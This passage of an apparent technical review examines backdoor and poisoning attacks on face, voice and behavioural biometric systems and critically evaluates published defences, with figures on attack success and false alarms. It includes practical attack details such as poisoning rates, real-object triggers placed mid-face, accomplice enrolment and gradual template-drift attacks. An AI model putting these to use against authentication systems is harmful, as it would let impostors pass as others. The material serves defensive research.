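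Large training sets make the calculations possible. Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, used CASIA-WebFace, which has 494,414 images of 10,575 people, an average of about 47 each. Thirty trusted images per person would still be 64% of the collection. A defender who used spectral signatures and assumed five poisoned images per person would delete about 79,000 images, or 16%.

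With so many classes, a tiny poisoning rate can also make up most of one class. If an attacker places 247 poisoned photographs, 0.05% of a collection this size, under the name of a person with the average 47 clean ones, 84% of that class would be poisoned. Robust statistics would then treat the poison as the normal data.

In *SoK*, a study of backdoors in complete face recognition systems, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning 0.05% of the training set reliably planted a backdoor in one network, while 0.01% failed. They suggest that at the lower rate too few training batches contain a poisoned image, so the network forgets the trigger between those batches. They therefore recommend limiting the number of photographs per person. On CASIA-WebFace, a limit of 100 would keep the poison under any one name to 0.02% of the data. However, the sunglasses attack by Chen and colleagues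 succeeded with less than 0.01% on a differently trained network, so such a limit may not protect every system. Counting photographs would not have exposed that attack either, because the number of clean photographs already varied widely from person to person.

Published tests on faces mostly leave out the people with the fewest photographs. Chen and colleagues excluded everyone with fewer than 100 images, which removed 312 of 1,595 people. The CCA-UD face test used the 12 people with the most images, and the benchmark by Le Roux and colleagues used the 256 with the most. Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, argue that deleting poisoned images, pruning neurons and unlearning all reduce accuracy, and that the loss is significant on small datasets.

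### Glasses, makeup and other ordinary variation

Suppose a person has 47 training photographs, and she is wearing sunglasses in five of them, all from one holiday. Those five form a small, tight group, 11% of her class, which is the pattern activation clustering is designed to detect. A new beard, different lighting, ten years of ageing or, for a voice system, a new microphone can produce the same pattern.

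An attacker can choose a trigger from the same range of variation. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks*, the sunglasses study, included a test with real glasses. Chen and colleagues photographed five people from five angles, once in sunglasses and once in reading glasses. They poisoned the training set with the photographs of four people, plus some digitally edited faces, and tested the backdoor on the fifth person.

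With 40 poisoned samples, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two of the five people. For the other three, the ASR stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses were less reliable, but with 80 poisoned samples they worked in at least one of each person's five photographs. Some of the successful photographs showed little more than the side of the frame. As with the digital sunglasses, other pairs had no effect, so a tester who tried a few of them would not have found the backdoor.

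In these experiments, a defender could not rely on inspecting the training photographs, because the team planted a backdoor using glasses blended in so faintly that people could hardly see them. Fully visible glasses then activated the backdoor. Starting from a network trained on clean faces made several digital triggers harder to plant, but it gave no clear protection against the real glasses.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test using 3,205 photographs they took of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects on or near the face. For each object, they trained three kinds of network on data in which a quarter of the images were poisoned, and repeated this with each volunteer as the target. They then ran four defences on the models for the six objects that worked best as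 triggers. The table shows the range of average ASRs across the three networks, the share of poisoned or triggered images that three of the defences found, and the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected.

| Object | ASR | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | STRIP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 96–100% | 43% | 44% | 34% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 94–100% | 47% | 41% | 41% | 10% |
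| Tattoo, outline | 95–99% | 54% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 95–99% | 48% | 44% | 21% | 0% |
| White tape | 81–98% | 41% | 41% | 39% | 30% |
| Bandana | 98–99% | 42% | 45% | 39% | 0% |
| Earrings | 58–85% | – | – | – | – |

For the six objects other than earrings, clean accuracy stayed at 98% or more on one network but fell to 90% in some models on the other two. Removing the images that spectral signatures flagged and then retraining the model lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Activation clustering had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%, so it was more likely to flag clean photographs than poisoned ones.

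Wenger and colleagues conclude that when the trigger is a real object, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples activate different neurons fails. But the amount of poison may explain the two filters' failure equally well. The training sets contained about 430 clean photographs, or 43 per person, and about 140 poisoned ones, all labelled as the same person. Poison made up roughly three quarters of that person's class. Neither filter is designed for a class that is mostly poison, and activation clustering also failed on such a class in the digit tests by Guo and colleagues, where the trigger was a digital square.

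STRIP's failure is better evidence about the objects themselves, because STRIP tests one input at a time and does not depend on the makeup of a class. With a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it missed 59% to 89% of the triggered photographs. A bandana or a tattoo fades when STRIP blends the photograph with another one, so the model's prediction changes as it would for a clean face. Neuron responses to clean and triggered photographs were also correlated, with values from 0.33 to 0.86.

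In a variant with 75 people, the attacker controlled only the photographs of the ten volunteers and chose a target from the other 65. The attack success rate (ASR) was still at least 97% for sunglasses, bandanas and both tattoos, 85% for dots and 68% for tape. The team did not test any defences in this more realistic setting.

Earrings were a poor trigger because of where people wear them. When the team digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR rose from 69% to 99%, and when they moved sunglasses off the face, it fell from 99% to 81%. Face networks rely mostly on the centre of the face, so a trigger works best there. Honest people also wear glasses, masks, plasters and makeup there, and *MakeupAttack* (2024) uses makeup as a trigger. A filter has to check this area to catch the most effective triggers, but it would flag many ordinary photographs if it treated every change there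 as suspicious.

A defender who knows that a model has a backdoor may still not know which object triggers it. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that included the right object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, in its top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for simply trying out the candidates.

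### People the model has never seen

A face network usually learns by classifying photographs by person. The developer then removes the classification layer and uses the rest of the network, called the extractor, to compute the representations for enrolment and matching. This is called open-set recognition because the system can enrol people who were not in the training data.

The backdoor then has no label to produce, so it gives all faces with the trigger similar representations, whoever they belong to. To use it, an attacker needs an accomplice who enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone who later wears the trigger can then pass as the accomplice. The ASR is now the share of pairs of different people who match when both wear the trigger.

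This leaves little for a filter to inspect. The accomplice's record shows a real person wearing glasses, under the right name. The poisoned photographs are in the extractor's training set, possibly under the name of someone unconnected to the building or bank under attack. An organisation that bought the extractor may never have had that training set.

Researchers disagree about how easily poisoned data alone can plant such a backdoor. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that attacks designed for classifiers performed poorly in open-set recognition. To make the attacks effective, the researchers needed a special training loss, which an attacker could use only with control over the training. Le Roux and colleagues planted backdoors with poisoned data alone and reached an attack success rate of up to 100%. In most of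 these experiments, though, they labelled 5% of the training set as one person. In a collection the size of CASIA-WebFace, that person would have almost 25,000 photographs, more than 500 times the average, and counting the photographs of each person would reveal the attack. Their tests at 0.05% are stronger evidence, because almost 250 photographs of one person would be harder to notice.

A complete system contains more than an extractor. One network finds the face in the picture and marks the eyes, nose and mouth, and the software uses these points to straighten the face. Another network, the liveness check, tries to reject printed photographs and screens. Le Roux and colleagues tested 20 combinations of networks, always with a backdoor in just one of them. They define the survival rate as

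$$\text{face found} \times \text{liveness check passed} \times \text{match accepted},$$

where each term is the share of triggered faces, or pairs of faces, that get through that step. It applies once the accomplice has enrolled. The table shows results for one combination.

| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Liveness check passed | Match accepted | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Small patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
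| Extractor | Faint stripes over the face | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Faint stripes over the face | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Face detector | Faint stripes over the face | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |

The patch almost always fooled the extractor, but four out of five faces carrying it never reached that stage. An ASR measured on the extractor alone can therefore greatly overstate the danger. Extra checks do not always help. When the team added an image-quality test, the survival rate for stripes fell from about 70% to 30%, but the rate for the patch rose from about 20% to 51% because more of the remaining faces passed the liveness check.

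The last row is the hardest case for data cleaning. The poisoned face detector puts the eyes and mouth in the wrong places, so the software rotates the face incorrectly. The extractor was not trained on such faces and gives them similar representations. Its own training data contains no poison, so cleaning that data would not help. A defender would have to clean the data for all three networks, which may come from three suppliers.

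Natural variation also hinders the attacker. Le Roux and colleagues trained an extractor with a beige sticky note as the trigger and photographed ten people holding a real one, nine times over two days. The survival rate was about 70% for pairs of photographs from the same day but about 20% for pairs from different days. Covering two sides of the note with a hand or drawing on it also stopped the trigger from working. People normally enrol long before an attacker would use the backdoor, so the lower figure is more relevant, although ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

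Attacks that replaced the accomplice with a trigger meant to match many enrolled people at once never had a success rate above 15.2%. Supervising enrolment and asking people to take off glasses and accessories would therefore block much of this threat without changing the training data.

Detectors can still work in open-set use. *STEP* (2026) describes one for triggered voice recordings that had an equal error rate of 1.2% in open-set speaker verification, so it missed 1.2% of triggered recordings when set to wrongly flag 1.2% of clean ones.

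### Ways in that bypass the training data

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that poisoning the training data is often unrealistic, because attackers rarely know which system they face and cannot change the data of a model that is already trained. In its attack, an accomplice instead enrols wearing a specially designed mask that makes different faces look alike to an ordinary, clean extractor. Le Roux and colleagues measured a survival rate of 23.6% for this attack in the pipeline described above, slightly higher than for their own patch backdoor. Because the attack poisons no training samples, none of the filters in this report applies to it.

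Attackers can also exploit template updating, in which some systems add newly accepted samples to a person's stored template as their face changes. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) showed that an attacker can do this with access to the camera and one picture of the victim. The attacker submits a series of altered samples, each close enough for the system to accept, which gradually move the template until it also matches the attacker's own face. This worked in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker knew the network, and in about 15% of cases when the network was unknown.

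From then on, the attacker needs no trigger. The victim can still log in and the system's error rates hardly change, so there is no reason to suspect an attack. Encrypting the template or storing it on a secure chip does not help, because the system itself changes the template.

A defender can check the direction of template updates, because malicious ones keep moving the template towards the same point, while ordinary changes should be less consistent. Lovisotto and colleagues report that a detector based on this caught over 99% of attacks after two malicious samples. But when they included natural variation that also pushes the template in one direction, the equal error rate was 7% to 14%. At the equal-error threshold, the system would refuse roughly one honest update in ten, including some from people whose appearance really had changed. Some systems avoid this trade-off by asking for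 a PIN or password before each update, which makes them somewhat less convenient.

### Behavioural biometrics

Phones can also check their users continuously by how they type, swipe or hold the device. *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor on recordings of 51 people doing four tasks. The tests used an LSTM, which processes the sequence step by step, and a 1D-CNN, which detects short local patterns. The table gives the results in that order.

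| Task | Impostors accepted, clean model | Impostors accepted, backdoored model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 16% / 18% | 24% / 27% | 29% / 35% |
| Reading a text | 18% / 20% | 23% / 26% | 31% / 36% |
| Browsing pictures | 26% / 29% | 32% / 36% | 25% / 30% |
| Tapping | 33% / 33% | 40% / 40% | 41% / 48% |

The baseline for the ASR is the middle column, which shows how often the same model accepts impostors without a trigger. The trigger raised acceptance by at most ten percentage points, and in the picture-browsing task the model accepted triggered samples less often than ordinary impostors. Lahrech and colleagues consider tapping the most vulnerable task and attribute this to its repetitiveness, but the model accepted 40% of impostors in that task without a trigger, which accounts for most of the high ASR.

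Poisoning reduced the system's general accuracy by about as much as the backdoor's own effect. It raised the acceptance rate for ordinary impostors by five to nine percentage points and the rejection rate for genuine users by three to nine. An ordinary test on clean data could reveal a change of that size if the developer had an unpoisoned model for comparison.

Poisoned samples would be hard to filter out of this data. Even a clean model mistakes a sixth to a third of impostors for the real user, so the representations of different people already overlap and poisoned samples are unlikely to form a separate group. The team found that the poisoned samples lay in regions dense with legitimate ones, but did not test any defences.

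### What mistakes cost

Losing half a percentage point of accuracy, which looks negligible on a benchmark, can cause many more false rejections in a large biometric system. Suppose automatic gates at a border handle 100,000 travellers a day and wrongly reject 1% of them, so officers have to check 1,000 people by hand. If filtering the training data raises the false non-match rate to 1.5%, officers have to check another 500 people a day, which takes almost 17 extra hours at two minutes each. At a bank, customers who are wrongly rejected would have to use a password or call customer service, and an attacker may find either easier to get past than the face check.

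The operator could lower the matching threshold to let these people through again, but the system would also accept more impostors. At a border or a bank, a single false match can do far more harm than a false rejection. If the operator instead leaves the poison in the data, the attacker can produce false matches at will.

A filter can sharply raise the error rate for a small group while barely changing the overall rate. Suppose a filter removes many photographs of a group that makes up 5% of travellers, and the group's false non-match rate rises from 1% to 5%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%, but a member of that group who used the system every day would be turned away about 18 times a year instead of four. This could happen if the filter flagged some people more often than others, as one of Livanos and Davidson's detectors did with people with beards. An operator therefore needs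 error rates for each group, measured after filtering and at the threshold the system uses.

Lost data is also hard to replace. A photograph of any frog can replace a deleted frog photograph, but replacing a photograph of Anna requires another photograph of her. The operator has to contact her, explain the purpose and record her again, ideally in the conditions that the deleted photographs covered. EU data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, and processing it generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Illinois requires a written release before a company collects face or voice data. The same rules can apply to the trusted samples that many detectors need.

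These difficulties also limit research. Wenger and colleagues found no public dataset in which many people wore the same object, so they had to make their own, with approval from an ethics board and written consent from every volunteer. The three real-object tests in this section involved five, ten and ten people.

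## Defences built for face and voice recognition

Photographs of a person are hard to replace, so researchers designing defences for biometric systems have mostly looked for ways to avoid deleting them. Some alter suspicious images and keep them. Others check the trained model, or each face presented to it.

### TrueBiometric: vote, then correct

In August 2025, Wahida and colleagues presented TrueBiometric, which checks images with vision-language models, systems that answer questions about pictures in text. It used five: Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1. Each model receives one image and a prompt to look for visual artefacts that could serve as a trigger. The prompt gives examples such as stickers, unnatural lipstick or blush, grainy noise, hidden watermarks, and hats or glasses that look digitally inserted. If at least three models flag the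 image as suspicious, it counts as poisoned.

The team first hoped that the same models could redraw flagged images without the trigger. Some declined, citing privacy or a lack of ability, and others returned incorrect faces. TrueBiometric therefore corrects images with projected gradient descent, a method best known for finding small changes that mislead a classifier. Let $f$ be a classifier trained only on clean images, $y$ the true label and $\ell$ the loss. Starting from the flagged image $x^{(0)}$, each step shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

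$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

$\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps each value within $\epsilon$, the noise budget, of its starting value. The aim is to produce an image that $f$ labels as $y$.

Wahida and colleagues set the budget $\epsilon$ with a trial run in which pixels may take any value from 0 to 1. They record the largest change to any pixel in any flagged image, $\Delta_{\max}$, and add 5%, so $\epsilon = 1.05\,\Delta_{\max}$. The final run takes up to 200 steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/200$.

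| Images | $\Delta_{\max}$ | Noise budget $\epsilon$ | Largest pixel change, average over corrected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (public figures) | 0.52 | 0.546 | 0.22 |
| LFW | 0.63 | 0.662 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.189 | 0.09 |

The paper calls these changes imperceptible, but a third of the full range is a large change for a single pixel. Studies of misleading changes to photographs often allow only about 0.03 of that range. The trial run also measures the trigger only indirectly, through how far an image moves under the classifier's gradients, and that distance depends on the classifier too.

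### What the 100% result covers

Wahida and colleagues report that TrueBiometric detects and corrects poisoned images with 100% accuracy. They tested 100 images from each of the three collections, with 10, 17 and 10 poisoned images respectively. One attack hides the features of a patch in an image that looks normal, and the other blends in makeup. The team submitted the images through the models' web interfaces and read each answer themselves to decide whether it meant "clean" or "poisoned".

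| | Grok-3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini-high | GPT-4.1 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images missed, of 37 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean faces flagged, of 173 | 29 | 57 | 49 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Clean CIFAR-10 images flagged, of 90 | 4 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The 100% is therefore a true positive rate, and the overall false positive rate was 3.0%. Detecting all 37 images is compatible with a true detection rate of about 92%, even if we treat the images as independent, which they aren't because many share a trigger. Makeup, the most realistic trigger in the study, seems to have appeared only in the ten poisoned PubFig images.

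Voting did not help here. Either OpenAI model alone would have found all the poison with two false alarms, while the vote raised eight. The same three models, Grok, Gemini and Claude, agreed on all six wrongly flagged faces. If they had made mistakes independently at their individual rates, they would have agreed on about two wrongly flagged faces in PubFig, but they agreed on five.

Wahida and colleagues do not report how often the vote flags people who simply wear glasses or makeup. The overall false-alarm rate for clean faces was 3.5%, or six false alarms. If a fifth of the people wore glasses, a hat or visible makeup, and all six false alarms fell on them, the false-alarm rate for that group would be about 17%.

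The prompt covers only accessories that look digitally inserted, to avoid flagging ordinary wearers. It would therefore also miss an attacker's photographs of people in real sunglasses, like those used in the tests by Wenger and colleagues. A broader prompt might catch those photographs but would also flag innocent wearers. Each model processes one image at a time, so it cannot detect that the same unusual pair appears repeatedly under one person's name.

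### Does the correction remove the trigger?

Under the threat model, the defender has no verified clean data, but the correction requires a classifier trained only on clean data. A defender who could train an accurate classifier on clean photographs of the same people could use it for recognition and would have much less need to repair the suspect set.

The correction also needs the true label. In a dirty-label attack, a photograph of Anna in purple sunglasses might carry the label "Ben". Correcting it towards "Ben" would make it look more like Ben to the classifier and might leave the sunglasses in place. The paper is inconsistent about which attacks it covers. Its threat model includes only clean-label attacks, but one of its illustrations shows makeup images with the target's label, and the conclusion lists clean-label attacks as future work.

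The problem is worse for incoming faces. TrueBiometric is supposed to run the same correction when someone presents a face for recognition, but nobody has a true label yet, since finding it is the system's job. In verification the user does claim an identity, but using that claim as the label would alter an impostor's photograph until the classifier matched it to the person they were pretending to be.

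Even with the right label, a changed prediction does not prove that the trigger is gone. Gradient descent can settle on any change that produces the desired answer, and changes unrelated to a trigger easily sway ordinary classifiers. The clean classifier has never learned the backdoor, so its answer is weak evidence about whether the trigger is still there. If it already recognises Anna in her sunglasses, its output does not push gradient descent to remove them.

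The paper's "corrective guarantee" theorem shows that if the budget is at least as large as the trigger, subtracting the trigger is an allowed change that restores the clean image. This follows almost immediately from the setup. The theorem also shows that any image close enough to the clean one will get the right label, but it does not show that the descent reaches such an image.

Training a recognition model on the corrected images and measuring its ASR and clean accuracy would settle much of this, but Wahida and colleagues report neither measurement. When they ran the correction on randomly selected clean images, the images barely changed and the predictions for them stayed the same. A false alarm may therefore do little harm during training, which is an advantage over deletion. Their comparison table lists a "negligible" accuracy loss, but they did not measure that loss in a retrained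 model. The table compares it with losses of 6–16% and about 2% for two older defences, figures that match tests on other kinds of images.

The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of images, which Wahida and colleagues consider a low overhead. Each image requires five queries to commercial services, so the half a million photographs in CASIA-WebFace would need almost 2.5 million queries, and every face would be sent to four companies. At the 3.5% rate, the vote would flag about 17,000 clean photographs. Wahida and colleagues acknowledge the delays, rate limits and privacy constraints. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the error rates of these five are out of date. Better models could improve the flagging, but the correction would still need a clean classifier and a true label.

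### The 2022 defence: a trained detector and random noise

TrueBiometric follows the approach of BA-BAM, a defence for face authentication that Zelenkova and colleagues introduced in 2022. Some researchers worked on both. Both defences flag suspicious training images, alter them and keep them, but BA-BAM flags them with a specially trained network and alters them with random noise.

To train the detector, the team poisoned about half of the 200,000 portraits in CelebA and fine-tuned an image network to tell poisoned images from clean ones. In tests on 372 poisoned images and up to 1,042 clean ones, the detector was right more than 99% of the time. A version trained on images of everyday objects did nearly as well, so the defender doesn't need clean photographs of the people enrolled. However, the team used the same method to poison the training and test images, so the detector may have learned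 the traces of that method. The study gives no reason to expect it to recognise makeup or real glasses.

Flagged images receive Laplace noise, which is centred on zero and produces occasional large values. Its scale for image $x_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert}{\max_j \lVert x_j-\bar x\rVert},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average image of the class and $\epsilon$ is now a setting for which smaller values mean more noise. Zelenkova and colleagues argue that poisoned images lie further from the average, so a clean photograph flagged by mistake would receive less noise. The sunglasses study by Chen, Liu and colleagues points the other way: a filter based on distance from the average image caught none of the poisoned faces. Clean photographs with an unusual pose or lighting could easily receive the most noise.

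The team first added noise to every image of the target person. The ASR fell to zero, but accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing between two options. Adding noise only to poisoned images worked much better. The reported ASR was at most 20%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, though in a model of 12 people it rose by 8.2 points. However, in the experiment used to set the noise level, the team selected the poisoned images by hand, so the results do not include the detector's mistakes.

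Little of the backdoor's own effect may have remained at an ASR of 20%, because models trained on clean data already mistook 21% to 31% of the attacker's photographs for the target without any trigger. That baseline seems high for a security system, but it reflects the recognition model more than the defence.

Zelenkova and colleagues chose AlexNet, an old network, because the attack succeeded on it every time. On a fully trainable ResNet with no defence, the same attack had a success rate of only 5.6%, and clean accuracy was 95%, compared with 93% for AlexNet. Switching networks would have been the better defence against this attack. The face data consisted of 1,560 images of the 12 people with the most photographs in LFW, so the test does not cover people with only a few photographs.

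### Comparing a suspect model with clean ones

Both of these defences examine photographs, so they cannot help an organisation that receives a finished network and suspects whoever trained it. Unnervik and Marcel judge the network by its weights. The defender trains several networks of the same design on clean data, learns what their weights normally look like, and treats a suspect network as backdoored if its weights are improbable by comparison.

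In their face experiments they examined one late layer, whose weights form a grid of 512 by 1,792 numbers. They treated it as a set of vectors, compressed them with principal component analysis, and described their distribution as a mixture of bell-shaped groups. If $w_j$ are the compressed vectors of a suspect network, its score is

$$P = \prod_j \sum_i \omega_i\, \mathcal N(w_j;\ \mu_i, \Sigma_i),$$

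where each group $i$ has a weight $\omega_i$, a centre $\mu_i$ and a covariance $\Sigma_i$. The defender sets a threshold on $P$.

Unnervik and Marcel fitted the mixture to 18 clean networks and tested it on 12 more clean ones and 22 with backdoors. Each backdoor used a digital trigger, such as a flower or a checkerboard, to let one particular person pass as another. The AUC was 1.0, so every clean network scored higher than every backdoored one. They had too few networks to choose a threshold on separate data. Even a threshold that raised no false alarms on 12 clean networks could raise them on around 20% of clean networks in general.

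The networks were also unusually easy to compare because all of them started from the same pretrained weights and further training changed only the last layers. The best-fitting mixture had as many groups as the layer had vectors, which suggests that each vector ended up in nearly the same place in every run. A clean network trained from a different starting point might look as strange as a backdoored one. The training also gave extra weight to the two people involved in each backdoor, and the detector may have picked up some of that weighting.

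The method needs the clean part of the training data and enough computing power to train many networks. It could suit a customer who owns reliable data and pays someone else to train on it, but a defender whose own dataset may be poisoned has no data known to be clean to compare against.

### Two models that check each other

In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) present a later method that no longer needs clean reference models and works in open-set recognition. It runs two face networks side by side and checks whether they agree about each incoming face. The paper compares it with ten earlier detectors, none of which had been evaluated in open-set recognition.

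Two networks describe the same face with different numbers, so the method first translates one representation into the other's terms. With $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two representations, it learns a matrix $W$ and a vector $c$ and scores the face by the cosine similarity

$$s = \frac{(We_1+c)\cdot e_2}{\lVert We_1+c\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}.$$

If a trigger makes one network describe Anna as Ben while the other still describes Anna, $s$ is low and the system rejects the query. Learning $W$ and $c$ took about 13,000 clean face images without names and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics processor. Neither network has to be clean, because an attacker would need to plant the same backdoor in both to evade the check, which is difficult if the networks come from different suppliers.

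Unnervik and colleagues tested 29 backdoored networks, 23 triggered by a large checkerboard on the cheek and six by a small square in the middle of the face. They chose the threshold based on the share of clean faces it rejected. The table summarises ten combinations of trigger and network pair, giving each equal weight.

| Clean faces rejected | Triggered faces missed, average | Triggered faces missed, range |
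|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 14.5–91.3% |
| 1% | 22.1% | 0.6–49.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 0–12.8% |

The method works well only at the 5% setting, which most operators would find burdensome. At the border gates in the earlier example, rejecting 5% of 100,000 daily travellers means 5,000 extra manual checks. The 1% setting would cut that to 1,000 but miss more than a fifth of triggered faces. Pairs of networks with the same design did much better with the large trigger, missing at most 1.5% at the 1% setting when only one network had a backdoor. Pairs with different designs, which a buyer who wants independent suppliers would more naturally choose, missed 37% and 49%.

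People with something on their face might be rejected more often than the 5% suggests. When neither network had a backdoor, the 5% setting rejected 13% to 31% of faces carrying a trigger pattern. Some of these rejections may have occurred because the threshold and the triggered faces came from different photograph collections. But covering part of a face, as a plaster or face mask does, could also make two networks without backdoors disagree.

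Unnervik and colleagues expect stronger backdoors to be easier to catch, because they push the two representations further apart. Their own backdoors were imperfect. In one example, the backdoored network had become worse at recognising the impostor even without the trigger. The system also has to run two networks for every query, and an operator can't tell from a low score which of them has the backdoor.

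### Triggered and replaced voice recordings

Voice systems face some of the same problems, with pitch and background noise instead of glasses and lighting. In *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025) address two attacks at once. One plants a backdoor with recordings that have a raised pitch and a short high tone hidden under the speech. The other replaces half of a user's recordings with the attacker's, so the system learns to accept the attacker's voice without any trigger.

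Their first check looks for the high tone and then scores each recording $x$ by

$$S(x) = w_1 f_0 + w_2 H + w_3\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_0)}{f_0} + w_4\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(H)}{H},$$

where $f_0$ is the average pitch, $H$ is the energy above 4 kHz, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ are tuned by hand or by search. It combines the results for all ten recordings in an account and marks the account as triggered, legitimate or in need of review. (As printed, the final rule calls an account legitimate when most of its recordings look triggered, which must be a slip, since the reported decisions go the other way.)

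A small neural network then sorts accounts into legitimate, triggered and replaced. It works on pairs of voice representations from the same account, so it can detect when two recordings don't seem to come from one person. It needs labelled examples of all three kinds, which means the defender must simulate both attacks.

The first check found essentially all the triggered accounts. In VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, it wrongly flagged 28 (3%) of about 940 untriggered accounts and sent 59 (6%) to review. In LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, it wrongly flagged 30 (1%) of about 2,110 and sent 112 (5%) to review. The second network was trained without the accounts under review. Because the score uses average pitch, people with naturally high voices may be more likely to be excluded, but Mohammadi and colleagues give no breakdown by speaker.

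The table shows the second network's results. The precision for replaced recordings in the merged data is derived from the recall and F1 score.

| | LibriSpeech | VoxCeleb | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the test | 534 | 204 | 641 |
| Replaced recordings: TPR / precision | 95% / 76% | 94% / 68% | 93% / 77% |
| Triggered recordings: TPR / precision | 98% / 81% | 96% / 71% | 96% / 73% |
| Reported ASR | 4.2% | 11.1% | 15.2% |

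Mohammadi and colleagues compare these success rates with 95% to 100% before the defence, but the two sets of figures measure different things. The figures from before the defence come from another study and show how often the trigger worked on an attacked system. Those from after it appear to be the share of triggered accounts that the second network missed. They are also based on few cases, since missing one account in 24 gives 4.2% and missing one in nine gives 11.1%. With 5% of accounts triggered, the LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb tests would have contained about 27 and ten triggered accounts, respectively.

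The results for replaced recordings may also be optimistic because the attackers' voices came from a single pool, so the network may have been trained on some of the same attackers it was tested on. Trigger detection is narrow, since the first check searches for the kind of tone the team itself inserted. A backdoor triggered by altered speech rhythm, which Mohammadi and colleagues mention in their review of attacks, might not affect the score. The first check takes about four to six seconds per account, fast enough to run at enrolment.

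### How the five defences compare

| Defence | What it judges | Clean data needed | Clean data flagged or rejected | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBiometric (Wahida and colleagues) | Each image | None to flag, a clean-trained classifier and true labels to correct | 3.0% flagged, then altered and kept | 300 images, 37 poisoned |
| BA-BAM (Zelenkova and colleagues) | Each training image | About 100,000 images of any faces or 50,000 of objects, plus as many poisoned ones | Under 1% of all test images misjudged | 12 people, 1,560 photographs |
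| Comparison with clean models (Unnervik and Marcel) | The whole model | The clean training data | No photographs, but possibly a clean model | 12 clean and 22 backdoored networks |
| Model pairing (Unnervik and colleagues) | Each query | About 13,000 unlabelled faces | 1–5% of queries at the usable settings | 29 backdoored networks |
| Voice defence (Mohammadi and colleagues) | Each account | Labelled accounts, with both attacks simulated | 1–3% flagged, 5–6% sent to review | 3,206 accounts, one kind of trigger |

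Model pairing is the easiest of these to add to a purchased face system, because it needs neither the training data nor access to the networks' weights. But like any input screening, it leaves the backdoor in place. BA-BAM is the only one of the three data-cleaning defences whose evaluation measures both the ASR and the clean accuracy of a recognition model trained on the treated data. All five studies added their triggers digitally, so none tested an object worn by a person or a sound played into a microphone.
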